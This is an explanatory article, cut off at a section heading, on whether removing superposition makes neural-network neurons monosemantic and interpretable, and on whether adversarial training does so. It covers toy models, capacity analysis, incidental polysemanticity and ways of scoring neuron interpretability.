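# Does removing superposition make neurons interpretable, and does adversarial training do it?

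## What it means for a neuron to stand for one concept

Each layer of an artificial neural network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, its activations. A neuron is one entry in that list. Training adjusts the weights between layers until the outputs are right, and what each neuron responds to is a by-product that nobody chose. Researchers who want to know how a trained network works often start with its neurons because a neuron is easy to examine. They can run a large set of photographs through an image classifier, pick out the ones that activate a particular neuron most strongly, and see what those photographs have in common.

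Some neurons clearly stand for one concept. InceptionV1, a Google image classifier also called GoogLeNet, has neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle and one that responds to dogs' heads from any viewpoint. But it also has neuron 4e:55, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found to respond to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. When they synthesised images that excite the neuron, they saw cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, suggesting that it doesn't just respond to a subtle trait that all three share. Neurons like this make a network much harder to understand. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider one at a time.

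A popular explanation for neurons that respond to several concepts is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions. If that is right, removing superposition should leave each neuron with one concept. The first question is whether it does. The second is about adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to make it fail and reportedly yields image classifiers that people find easier to interpret. Does it make the neurons interpretable, and if so, does it work by removing superposition? Both questions involve quantities that are easy to confuse: how much superposition a layer has, how many concepts a neuron responds to, and how easily a person can interpret that neuron.

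### Features, directions and neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as redness, a floppy ear or text in French. A more exact definition is hard to give. Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a paper mostly from the AI company Anthropic that introduced much of the subject's vocabulary. If any function of the input can be a feature, then "cat or car" is as good a feature as "cat", and neuron 4e:55 would count as representing a single feature. If only properties that people understand qualify, then a chemical regularity that a network discovered before chemists did would not be a feature. Their working definition was a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They conceded that this is slightly circular and were not strongly committed to it.

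Most of the literature also treats a feature as a direction. The activations of a layer with $m$ neurons form a point in $m$-dimensional space, where each neuron is a coordinate axis and each feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$. When features are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, the activation is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \ldots$. If the directions are the columns of a matrix $W$, each row lists how strongly one neuron responds to each feature. A monosemantic neuron responds to only one feature, so its row has one nonzero entry. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. They must be unrelated because a neuron that fires for wheels, bonnets and headlights may just be a car detector.

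Superposition occurs when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $m$ dimensions can contain at most $m$ directions at right angles to each other, so some features must overlap, and the presence of one causes a faint false activation of another, called interference. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then rarely occur together. According to the capacity explanation, this is why a network with too few neurons benefits from sharing them among features.

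### Superposition and polysemanticity in two neurons

A layer of two neurons is enough to show that superposition and polysemanticity differ. In this example, the layer applies no nonlinearity of its own. The next step reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction and setting any negative result to zero (a rectified linear unit, or ReLU). The table gives three ways to fill such a layer. The last column shows features per dimension, which is the sum of the squared entries of $W$ divided by the number of neurons. A value above 1 indicates superposition.

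| Layer | Feature directions | Neuron 1 responds with | Neuron 2 responds with | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Three features in two dimensions | (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.87, −0.87 | 1.5 |
| (b) Two features, rotated by 45 degrees | (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) | 0.71, −0.71 | 0.71, 0.71 | 1 |
| (c) Two features on one neuron, the other idle | (1, 0), (−1, 0) | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | 1 |

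Layer (a), a worked example from the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), spaces three feature directions evenly around a circle, so any two have a dot product of −0.5. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the two false readings to zero, so recovery is perfect. When two features are present at full strength, each is recovered at half its value. When all three are, the directions cancel, the activation is zero, and no decoder can tell that input from an empty one. Superposition makes both neurons in this layer polysemantic.

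In layer (b) both neurons are just as mixed, since each responds to both features at a strength of 0.71. But the feature directions are at right angles (their dot product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0), so the features do not interfere, and the readings are exact even when both are present. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own neuron, so the mixing depends on the choice of axes.

In layer (c), two features push the first neuron's activation in opposite directions, and the second neuron is unused. Either feature can be recovered exactly when it occurs alone, but when both occur they cancel and appear absent. If each is present on 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the other, this happens on one input in 400. Using the second neuron for one of the features would remove the error, so a shortage of dimensions cannot be why they share a neuron. A network might end up in this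 state because of its random starting weights, a possibility that *Incidental polysemanticity* explores.

Whether layer (c) counts as superposition depends on the definition. If superposition means having more features than dimensions, (c) has none, because it has two of each. Under the formal definition that Shi and colleagues adopt, the feature directions must overlap and a single decoder must be able to recover every feature to within a stated tolerance. Layer (c) meets this definition if its features are rare enough. Shi and colleagues therefore add a separate measure, the number of recoverable features per dimension, which exceeds 1 only when the layer holds more features than it has dimensions. Comparing the number of features with the number of dimensions is the better way to test the capacity explanation, because that explanation is about having too few dimensions for the features.

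Removing superposition is necessary for every neuron in a layer to be monosemantic, but it is not sufficient, as (b) and (c) show. If each of a layer's $m$ neurons responds to at most one feature, the layer can represent at most $m$ features, because each feature needs at least one neuron. A layer that represents more than $m$ features must therefore contain a polysemantic neuron, though it may contain monosemantic ones too.

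Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, made this argument after noticing that many researchers and grant-makers treated the two terms as synonyms. On Chan's account, superposition is a hypothesis about why the polysemanticity people observe in networks happens. It assumes that features are directions and that they outnumber the dimensions. Neurons could respond to both cats and cars even if either assumption were false. If researchers confuse the two terms, a method that untangles layers like (b) may seem to have removed superposition when it has only solved the easier problem. Chan puts much of the work on "disentangled" representations in this category, since it generally assumes far fewer underlying variables than the network has dimensions.

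### Why a feature would line up with a neuron at all

If the rotated layer (b) works exactly as well as the unrotated one, why should anyone expect features to align with individual neurons?

In a purely linear hidden layer there is no reason to expect it. The basic toy network of Elhage and colleagues compresses its input to $h = Wx$ and reconstructs it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^TWx + b)$, where $b$ is a set of constants that training also adjusts. The weights enter the output only through the product $W^TW$. Now replace $W$ by $QW$, where $Q$ is any rotation:

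$$(QW)^T(QW) = W^TQ^TQW = W^TW.$$

The middle step holds because a rotation followed by its reverse changes nothing, so $Q^TQ$ is the identity. Both versions give the same output for every input, so they have the same loss. Training therefore doesn't favor the version whose neurons each stand for one concept over the infinitely many rotated versions whose neurons don't. The same holds for word embeddings, the vectors with which language models represent words, and for the residual stream, the running vector that the layers of a transformer read from and add to, so it makes little sense to ask whether a single coordinate of such a vector is interpretable.

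Applying a nonlinearity to each coordinate separately makes the rotated and unrotated layers behave differently. If we put a ReLU on the hidden layer in (b) and present the second feature alone, the ReLU changes the activation from (−0.71, 0.71) to (0, 0.71). The reading for each feature is then 0.5, so the second feature is recovered at half strength and the first appears to be present when it is not. The same ReLU leaves the unrotated layer, which has one feature per neuron, unchanged. Coordinates that the architecture treats specially in this way form a privileged basis, and Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for them. Neurons in this sense include the units of convolutional image networks and those in the feedforward blocks of transformers.

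A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with neurons but does not guarantee it. Chan lists ways alignment could fail even when the network has more dimensions than it needs. Training may stop at a solution that is good but messy. Sparsity makes this worse, because if two features rarely occur together, the penalty for mixing them is tiny and other pressures can outweigh it. Two properties that tend to occur together may also share a neuron because one weighted blend of them is nearly as useful as both. Finally, mixing may be useful for the computation itself. To multiply two numbers, a small ReLU network can use the identity $xy = \tfrac{1}{4}(x+y)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x-y)^2$, and its neurons will then respond to sums and differences. Somebody who varied $x$ and $y$ one at a time would conclude that the neurons were polysemantic, even though the problem has exactly two dimensions.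 (Chan grants the reply that $x+y$ and $x-y$ were the real features.) Chan had not demonstrated any of this in a full-sized network and thought that superposition probably does cause a substantial share of the polysemanticity people observe, so the argument shows that the question is open.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make a network err. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier give it a label of their choosing. With changes that a person can hardly see, they made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the day, label a series of randomly chosen pictures as ostriches. The choice of change matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between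 0 and 1, adversarial distortions with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable to a person, but the classifier still got about half of them right.

Adversarial training puts such inputs into the training itself. The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

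$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\ y_i\big).$$

This is the version for a training set of $N$ examples, where $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $x_i$ is a training input, $y_i$ is its correct label and $\ell$ is the loss. The set $\mathcal{S}$ is the attacker's budget, meaning the changes the attacker may make to an input; a common choice lets each pixel change by at most a fixed amount. The inner maximization finds the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to make the loss on the changed inputs as small as possible. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that raises the loss and, whenever a step exceeds the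 budget, moves the input back to the nearest permitted point.

A network is robust to perturbations of a given size if its outputs stay accurate under them, so a claim of robustness must include the size. Robustness also comes in degrees. Under the strongest attacks tested, Mądry and colleagues' 2017 networks were more than 89 per cent accurate on handwritten digits but only 46 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

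### How people measure whether a neuron is interpretable

The oldest method, which found the cats and cars, is to collect the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask a person to name what they share. But people are good at finding common features. In the paper that named adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues compared images that maximised single neurons with images that maximised random directions in the same layer, and the random directions gave equally coherent sets. A coherent set is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is special. Their comparison relied on visual inspection, and stricter matching seems to favour neurons. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites earlier work in which neurons matched meaningful concepts more closely than random directions did. Top-activating inputs also don't show what activates a neuron more weakly.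 Olah and colleagues put InceptionV1's curve detectors through seven kinds of test and still could not rule out a rare second trigger, or one that activates the neuron more weakly.

Feature visualisation starts from noise and adjusts an image step by step to raise a neuron's activation. Everything in the finished image is there because it excited the neuron, so the method provides causal evidence that a collection of photographs cannot. But the image may be a blend. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), the procedure often produced the same hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub for one neuron, even from different starting images. You can't tell from the image alone whether that neuron stands for one strange concept or two ordinary ones.

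Forced-choice tests score a unit's interpretability instead of relying on the experimenter's impression. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed online workers nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then asked which of two new images activates it more. The unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers, and guessing would score 0.5 on average. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks. Every network scored around 0.8 when the reference images were natural photographs, and lower when they were synthesised visualisations. These scores overstate how interpretable the units are, because the new images came from the extremes of each unit's activation range. Scores fell dramatically when the pairs were less extreme.

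A forced-choice score is also weak evidence of how many concepts a neuron has. If neuron 4e:55 were tested this way, the reference images would include cats and cars, one of the new images would show a cat, and most people would choose it. The neuron could score well however unrelated its triggers are, because the worker has seen all of them. The test measures whether a person can predict the neuron's responses, which is worth knowing but is different from monosemanticity.

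Selectivity scores need labelled data but no human judges. A common version takes a neuron's mean response to the class that activates it most, subtracts its mean response to all other classes pooled together, and divides by the sum of the two. A score of 1 means that the neuron responds only to that class. Pooling can hide a second meaning. With a hundred classes, a neuron that responds at 1.0 to cats, 0.9 to cars and zero to everything else has a pooled mean of about 0.009 over the 99 other classes, so it scores 0.98 despite having two unrelated meanings. The score can also be too low, because a clean detector of fur or curves appears unselective if the labels name only whole objects.

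Researchers have automated the judging for language models and, increasingly, for vision models. One language model reads the passages that activate a neuron and writes an explanation, which a second model uses to predict the neuron's activation on each word or word fragment. The score measures how well these predictions track the real values. Chan cites a result for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in which only 5,203 of roughly 307,000 neurons (under 2 per cent) received a short explanation that captured more than half of the variance in their activity. A neuron may score poorly because it mixes several concepts, responds to a single one that is hard to put into words, or responds to nothing in particular. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) grouped each neuron's activations by meaning before explaining them, and found mixtures that a single explanation had hidden.

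Some image work now scores the two properties separately. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses one measure for how clear the common theme of a neuron's examples is and another for whether the examples contain several distinct meanings. It also compares such measures with people's judgements. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) automates the scoring of single units in vision networks and reports that its measure correlates well with human results. Such an automated score measures what the human test measured, which is interpretability, so it doesn't show how many concepts a unit stands for.

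### The chain of claims

The case that removing superposition makes neurons interpretable depends on three claims. The first is that superposition causes neurons in trained networks to respond to several concepts. If the cause is instead chance at initialisation, the choice of loss function, or the benefit of spreading a feature over several neurons when activations are noisy, a network could lose all its superposition and still have neurons that respond to several concepts. The second is that reducing superposition lowers the number of concepts per neuron in practice, which layer (b) shows it need not do. The third is that neurons with fewer concepts are easier for people to interpret, which may not hold if people have no word for the one concept a neuron responds to.

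Elhage and colleagues pointed out that overlapping features interfere with each other, so an attacker can disturb one by making small changes to many others. They suggested that networks which resist attack might therefore be more interpretable. This explains the reports about robust image classifiers only if superposition makes networks easier to attack, adversarial training reduces superposition even though other defences may be available, and that reduction is what makes the neurons clearer. A rival account gives a different cause for the clearer neurons. Ordinary networks rely partly on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on normal data but stop doing so under a small perturbation. People cannot see many of these patterns, so training that removed them could make the remaining neurons look clearer even if the layer held as many features per dimension as before.

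## Toy networks with more features than neurons

The first claim in the chain, that superposition makes neurons respond to several concepts, is hard to check in a full-sized network because nobody has a list of the features it represents. Elhage and colleagues got around this by inventing the features. In their toy networks, each input is a list of $n$ numbers, and each number is one feature. A feature is absent (zero) with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The basic network, introduced above, has to squeeze the $n$ features into $m$ hidden dimensions, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and then reconstruct them:

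$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^Th + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^TWx + b).$$

The same matrix writes the features in and reads them out, so there is no doubt about which direction $W_i$ stands for which feature. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction, with each feature weighted by its importance $I_i$:

$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2.$$

Importance represents how much a feature would help with a real task. For example, a floppy-ear detector is very useful to a classifier that tells dog breeds apart.

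With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity. When every feature was always present, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and did not represent the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it represented four features, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger networks behaved similarly, with the less important features sharing dimensions first. A version without the final ReLU never made features share dimensions, and represented only the $m$ most important however sparse the features were. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results.

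### Why sharing pays when features are rare

Two forces determine what the network learns. For the version without a ReLU, the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2.$$

The first term shrinks as the network represents more features. The second, interference, grows as their directions overlap. Without a ReLU, a single present feature causes false readings for every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. Making features rarer therefore reduces the benefit of representing more of them and the interference in the same proportion, so sharing never becomes worthwhile.

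The ReLU changes the second term. When a single feature is present at full strength, the loss is

$$\sum_i I_i\,\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2+b_i)\big)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2.$$

As in layer (a) of the earlier table, the ReLU turns negative false readings into zero, so interference between directions that point away from each other causes no error when only one feature is present. A negative bias does the same for small positive overlaps. For example, a bias $b_j$ of −0.1 removes a false reading of 0.1. It also subtracts 0.1 from true readings, so the network has to adjust the lengths of its feature directions to compensate. Once the ReLU and the bias have removed most of the single-feature errors, the remaining error comes mainly from inputs on which several features are present at once. If each feature is present with probability $p = 1-S$,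 the benefit of representing one more is proportional to $p$, while the chance that two particular features are both present is $p^2$, so representing extra features becomes more worthwhile as features get rarer.

### Two opposed features in one dimension

The smallest case is layer (c) from the earlier table without its idle neuron. It has two equally important features, each either 0 or 1, and a single hidden dimension with $W = (1, -1)$. The network makes an error only when both features are present and cancel, which gives a squared error of 2. This happens with probability $p^2$, so the average error is $2p^2$.

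The alternative is to store one feature perfectly and drop the other. Always guessing 0 for the dropped feature gives an average loss of $p$, and Shi and colleagues compare sharing with this guess. The bias lets the network guess the feature's average value instead, which lowers the loss to $p(1-p)$. Sharing has a lower loss than this whenever $p$ is below 1/3. If each feature is present on 5 per cent of inputs, the loss is 0.005 for sharing and 0.0475 for dropping a feature, nearly ten times as much.

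Shi and colleagues also use this case to show how much recovering the features depends on the ReLU. At $p = 0.05$, the ReLU readings recover about 95 per cent of each feature's variance, and this approaches 100 per cent as the features get rarer. The best linear reading recovers half of the variance, however rare the features are.

To include importance in the same calculation, let the first feature have importance 1 and the second importance $v$. The loss is now $(1+v)p^2$ from sharing, $vp(1-p)$ from dropping the second feature, and $p(1-p)$ from dropping the first. At $p = 0.05$, sharing gives the lowest loss when $v$ is between 1/18 and 18. Outside that range, the loss is lowest when the dimension represents only the more important feature. At $p = 0.3$, the range narrows to between 0.75 and 1.33, and when $p$ is above 1/3 there is no such range.

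Elhage and colleagues mapped the same three outcomes by training ten networks at each combination of sparsity and relative importance. Their features took continuous values, so the exact boundaries differ from the ones above, but the same regions appeared and the changes between them looked abrupt. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved a version without the bias and found a fourth outcome. When both features are common and important, the best weights can be about (0.71, 0.71). The hidden unit then responds equally to both features, so they can't be distinguished from its output.

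### Features per dimension

The last column of the earlier table gave features per dimension. The measure works because a feature that the network represents has a direction of length about 1, and one that it ignores has length about 0, so the squared entries of $W$ add up to a rough count of the represented features:

$$\frac{\lVert W\rVert_F^2}{m}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \lVert W_i\rVert^2.$$

The opposed pair has $(1+1)/1 = 2$ features per dimension. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that this ratio rose unevenly with sparsity, leveling off at 1, where each represented feature has its own dimension, and again at 2, where the features form opposed pairs. They also compared the ratio with how easily an attacker could disturb the network's output.

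The measure gives no information about individual neurons, because rotating $W$ leaves the sum of its squared entries unchanged. A value of 1 also doesn't guarantee that a network has kept its features separate. In McGrath's solution, the ratio is $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, the same as for a unit with one cleanly stored feature, even though McGrath's unit responds to two features.

The ratio also doesn't show which features share dimensions. In toy networks, training tended to place features that always occurred together at right angles, and features that never occurred together in opposite directions, since these could not interfere with each other. If real networks behave the same way, a polysemantic neuron should combine concepts that rarely appear in the same input. These concepts would look unrelated to a person, as cats and cars do.

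### From one feature per neuron to several

The networks described so far have a linear hidden layer and so no privileged basis. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU on the hidden layer too, so that $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$. They gave this network ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons. Small networks of this kind are hard to train, so they trained 1,000 at each sparsity level and kept the one with the lowest loss. These are the arrangements they found:

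| Chance that a feature is present | Neurons with one feature | Neurons with several | Features stored on the mixed neurons | Features represented in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

The mixed neurons work as a code, representing features by combinations of active neurons. In the second row, two neurons represent three features: one feature activates only the first neuron, another only the second, and the third both. With eight features in five neurons, one neuron separates the more important features from the less important ones. Each important feature then activates three of the other four neurons, and each unimportant feature activates one of them, which gives four combinations of each kind. In the last row, a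 pair of neurons represents each feature. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so if each feature has its own pair, each neuron responds to four features.

A layer can therefore contain both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, as layers in real networks do. But the number of polysemantic neurons doesn't rise in proportion to the amount of superposition. The layer represents only 1.6 features per neuron by the time it has no monosemantic neurons left, so a modest amount of superposition can be enough to eliminate them.

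Elhage and colleagues acknowledged a serious weakness in this network. Copying the input doesn't require a hidden ReLU, so the ReLU is only an obstacle. If the hidden layer has a bias, training makes the bias large enough to keep the neurons' inputs positive, where a ReLU does nothing. They therefore built another network to compute the absolute value of each feature, which does require the ReLU. The features now range from −1 to 1, and the natural solution uses two neurons per feature, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. A network with three features and six neurons learned exactly this solution.

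They then repeated the task with 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough to handle 20 features without sharing neurons. When each feature was present at least 30 per cent of the time, all the neurons were monosemantic. At 10 per cent, a few were slightly polysemantic. At 3 per cent, a small number were highly polysemantic, and these handled the less important features. At 0.1 per cent, every neuron was highly polysemantic. The shift seen in the previous experiment therefore also occurred in a network whose neurons had to compute something.

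These networks sometimes limited interference by sharing a neuron unequally between two features. For example, a neuron might have input weights of 2 for feature A and −½ for feature B, and output weights of ½ for A and 2 for B. When A is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, so the output for A is correctly 1, but B gets a false output of 4. When B is −1, the activation is ½, so the output for B is correctly 1, and A gets a false output of only ¼. A second neuron counters the large error by suppressing B's output whenever A is present.

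At intermediate sparsity, many neurons had one large weight and a few small ones. Almost all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from its main feature, so a researcher who looked only at those would think the neuron was monosemantic. Elhage and colleagues point out that language-model neurons also often look interpretable at their strongest activations and mixed at weaker ones.

### How a layer divides its capacity

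These experiments show which features end up sharing but don't fully explain why. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treated the question as one of dividing a budget. They defined the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i=\frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}.$$

The sum in the denominator includes the feature itself. If a feature has a dimension to itself, all the other terms in the sum are zero and its capacity is 1. Each member of an opposed pair has a capacity of $1/(1+1) = 1/2$, and a dropped feature has a capacity of 0. Scherlis and colleagues proved that the capacities in a layer add up to at most its number of dimensions. If extra capacity always lowers the loss, the best solution reaches this limit, so one feature can gain capacity only if others lose it.

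A network divides its capacity best when a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares. Otherwise, the network could improve by moving capacity from one feature to another. Some features are so important that extra capacity reduces the loss more for them than for the sharing features until they fill a whole dimension. Others are so unimportant that even a small amount of capacity would reduce the loss less than it would for the sharing features, so they get none.

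To get exact numbers, Scherlis and colleagues studied a network that has to predict $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, by adding up the squared activations of too few neurons. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, its expected loss is

$$(k-1)\sum_i\big(\lVert W_i\rVert^2-v_i\big)^2 \;+\; 2\sum_{i\neq j}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2.$$

These are the benefit of representing features and the cost of interference, as described earlier. The balance between them depends on the kurtosis $k$, which is the average fourth power of a feature. It is large when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally far from it, so sparse features have high kurtosis. A feature that is present with probability $p$, and uniformly distributed around zero when present, has a kurtosis of $1.8/p$, which is 1.8 if it is always present and 36 if it is present 5 per cent of the time.

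When the kurtosis is 3 or less, the network does best by giving the most important features a dimension each and dropping the others. Above 3, each increase in a feature's capacity helps less than the one before, so features of middling importance share dimensions. A feature with importance $v_i$ then gets its own dimension if $v_i \geq \lambda$ and is dropped if $v_i \leq 2\lambda/(k-1)$, where $k$ is the kurtosis and $\lambda$ is whatever value makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. For example, take four features with importances 3, 1, 1 and 0.1, a kurtosis of 36 and two dimensions. Then $\lambda$ is about 1.89, so the first feature gets a whole dimension, the middle two get half of the other each, and the last gets nothing.

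Whether the most important features get their own dimension depends on the architecture. Scherlis and colleagues tested their own network and that of Elhage and colleagues, each with three nonlinearities. In the Scherlis network, a feature's capacity rose steadily with its importance. In the Elhage network, it stayed near ½ over a wide range of importance, and with six features in three dimensions, a feature could still share a dimension when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others.

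The networks also differed in how many features shared the same dimensions. Elhage and colleagues' network tended to split its features into small groups at right angles to each other, so with well-chosen axes each neuron would mix only a few features. The quadratic network put all the features that shared dimensions into one large group, so its neurons mixed many features whichever axes were chosen. Two layers with the same number of features per dimension could therefore differ greatly in how many features each neuron responds to.

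The capacity analysis explains when features share dimensions, but not whether a feature with its own dimension aligns with a single neuron. Scherlis and colleagues describe a feature with a capacity of 1 as represented monosemantically, but rotating $W$ does not change capacity. Rotation also leaves the output of their quadratic network unchanged, because the sum of squared activations is the squared length of $Wx$. Nothing in that network would therefore align such a feature with a single neuron. They note that rotation is a separate cause of polysemanticity and set it aside. The hidden-ReLU experiments are needed to connect their analysis with neurons.

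### Whether a shortage of neurons is enough

In the hidden-ReLU networks, having sparse features and too few neurons to give each its own was enough to produce polysemantic neurons. The networks in the table had the lowest loss out of 1,000 attempts, so their polysemantic neurons are unlikely to be accidents of training.

Sparse features and a shortage of neurons don't always lead neurons to share features, because the task and the loss function also matter. Shi and colleagues describe a series of experiments on networks with 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. In the first, by Braun and colleagues, the network seemed to compute more features than it had neurons, because its loss was lower than that of a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues found that the set-up had added an unintended mixing of the features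 to the task, and the advantage disappeared when they removed it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained on the clean task with the usual squared error, and the network handled half the features and dropped the others. When they raised the error to the fourth power instead, the network spread its errors over all 100 features, with each neuron serving 10 to 12 of them. With a fourth power, a few large errors add much more to the loss than many small ones, so dropping a feature increases the loss more.

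Later theory also separates storing features from computing with them. A layer of $m$ neurons can store a number of sparse features that grows exponentially with $m$. Shi and colleagues review a proof by Adler and Shavit that computation is more limited. It covers networks with fixed depth and numerical precision that must be able to compute any task in a large family, such as any chosen list of ANDs between pairs of features. The number of outputs such a network can compute grows no faster than about $m^2/\log m$. A single specialised task can need fewer neurons, so this does not cap what one trained network computes. Even so, results about storage, including most of the toy experiments, may overstate how many features a layer can compute with.

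The evidence that real networks resemble toy networks is indirect. Elhage and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons are more common in the later layers of InceptionV1. Their account would predict this if later layers represent rarer features, as floppy ears are rarer than edges. But nobody had measured how sparse those features were, and later layers differ from early ones in many other ways.

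The experiments are much weaker evidence for the converse, that removing superposition is enough to make neurons monosemantic. In the hidden-ReLU networks, superposition disappeared when features became common, and the neurons were then monosemantic. But making features common changes the data as well as the amount of superposition. Elhage and colleagues also removed superposition from their toy networks by penalising the sum of the absolute hidden activations, which raised the loss, and they briefly tried adversarial training. The penalty is a poor test because it pushes features onto single neurons whether or not there is any superposition to remove. A feature stored on one neuron at strength 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while the same feature spread over two neurons at about 0.71 each adds about 1.41.

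A cleaner test would keep the features sparse and provide more neurons than they need. The absolute-value network with three features and six neurons comes closest. Its neurons were monosemantic, but it had exactly as many as it needed. If a network with spare neurons still had polysemantic ones, a shortage of neurons could not explain them.

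## Toy networks with neurons to spare

Researchers have also trained toy networks with more neurons than features, and some of the neurons still mixed features. Something in the training other than a shortage of neurons must therefore have caused the mixing.

### How chance puts two features on one neuron

One possible cause is a network's random initial weights. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) showed that these weights can by chance tie two unrelated features most strongly to the same neuron, and that training can then strengthen the overlap. They call the result incidental polysemanticity.

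*Incidental polysemanticity*, an earlier report from the same project, works through the mechanism in a network that resembles the basic one of Elhage and colleagues. It has $n$ features and at least as many neurons, $m$, and it reconstructs its input as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^TWx)$, without biases. Each training input contains a single feature at strength 1. The loss includes an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute hidden activations multiplied by a small constant $\lambda$. If $W_{ki}$ is the weight of feature $i$ on neuron $k$, the loss is

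$$L=\sum_i\Big[\big(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\big)^2+\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2+\lambda\sum_k|W_{ki}|\Big].$$

The first two terms are zero when every feature direction has length 1 and no two directions have a positive dot product. Giving each feature its own neuron meets these conditions, and so does layer (c) of the first table, in which two features push one neuron in opposite directions. The penalty is the same for both arrangements, because a feature stored on one neuron at strength 1 adds $\lambda$ to the loss whether or not another feature uses the same neuron. The arrangement the network ends up with therefore depends on how training proceeds.

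At the start, every feature has a small random weight on every neuron, and one of these weights happens to be the largest. If we ignore the other features for now, and absorb a constant factor into $\lambda$, each weight changes at the rate

$$\frac{d|W_{ki}|}{dt}=\big(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\big)\,|W_{ki}|-\lambda.$$

The upward push is proportional to the weight, while the downward push is the same for every weight. Weights above the threshold $\lambda/(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)$ therefore grow, and weights below it shrink. The length of the direction soon settles just below 1, where the two pushes balance, and the threshold is then about $1/\sum_k|W_{ki}|$. Suppose a feature has weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.33 on three neurons. They add up to 1.63, so the threshold is about 0.61. The first weight grows and the other two shrink, which lowers the sum and raises the threshold. After a training time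 of roughly $1/\lambda$, only the largest weight is left.

This winner-take-all process depends on the penalty, which gives the linear hidden layer a privileged basis. Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the neurons can also lead to incidental polysemanticity. Independent Gaussian noise of equal size on every neuron would not, because it looks the same after a rotation and so does not push features towards single neurons.

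Suppose two features both have their largest weight on the same neuron. As their other weights vanish, they come to depend on that neuron. If their weights on it have the same sign, the dot product of the two directions is positive, so the second term of the loss pushes both weights toward zero. One or both soon reach it, and a feature that loses its weight has to use another neuron. If the signs differ, the dot product is negative and the ReLU turns the false reading into zero. Nothing then pushes the features apart, so the neuron stays polysemantic.

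### How many neurons end up shared

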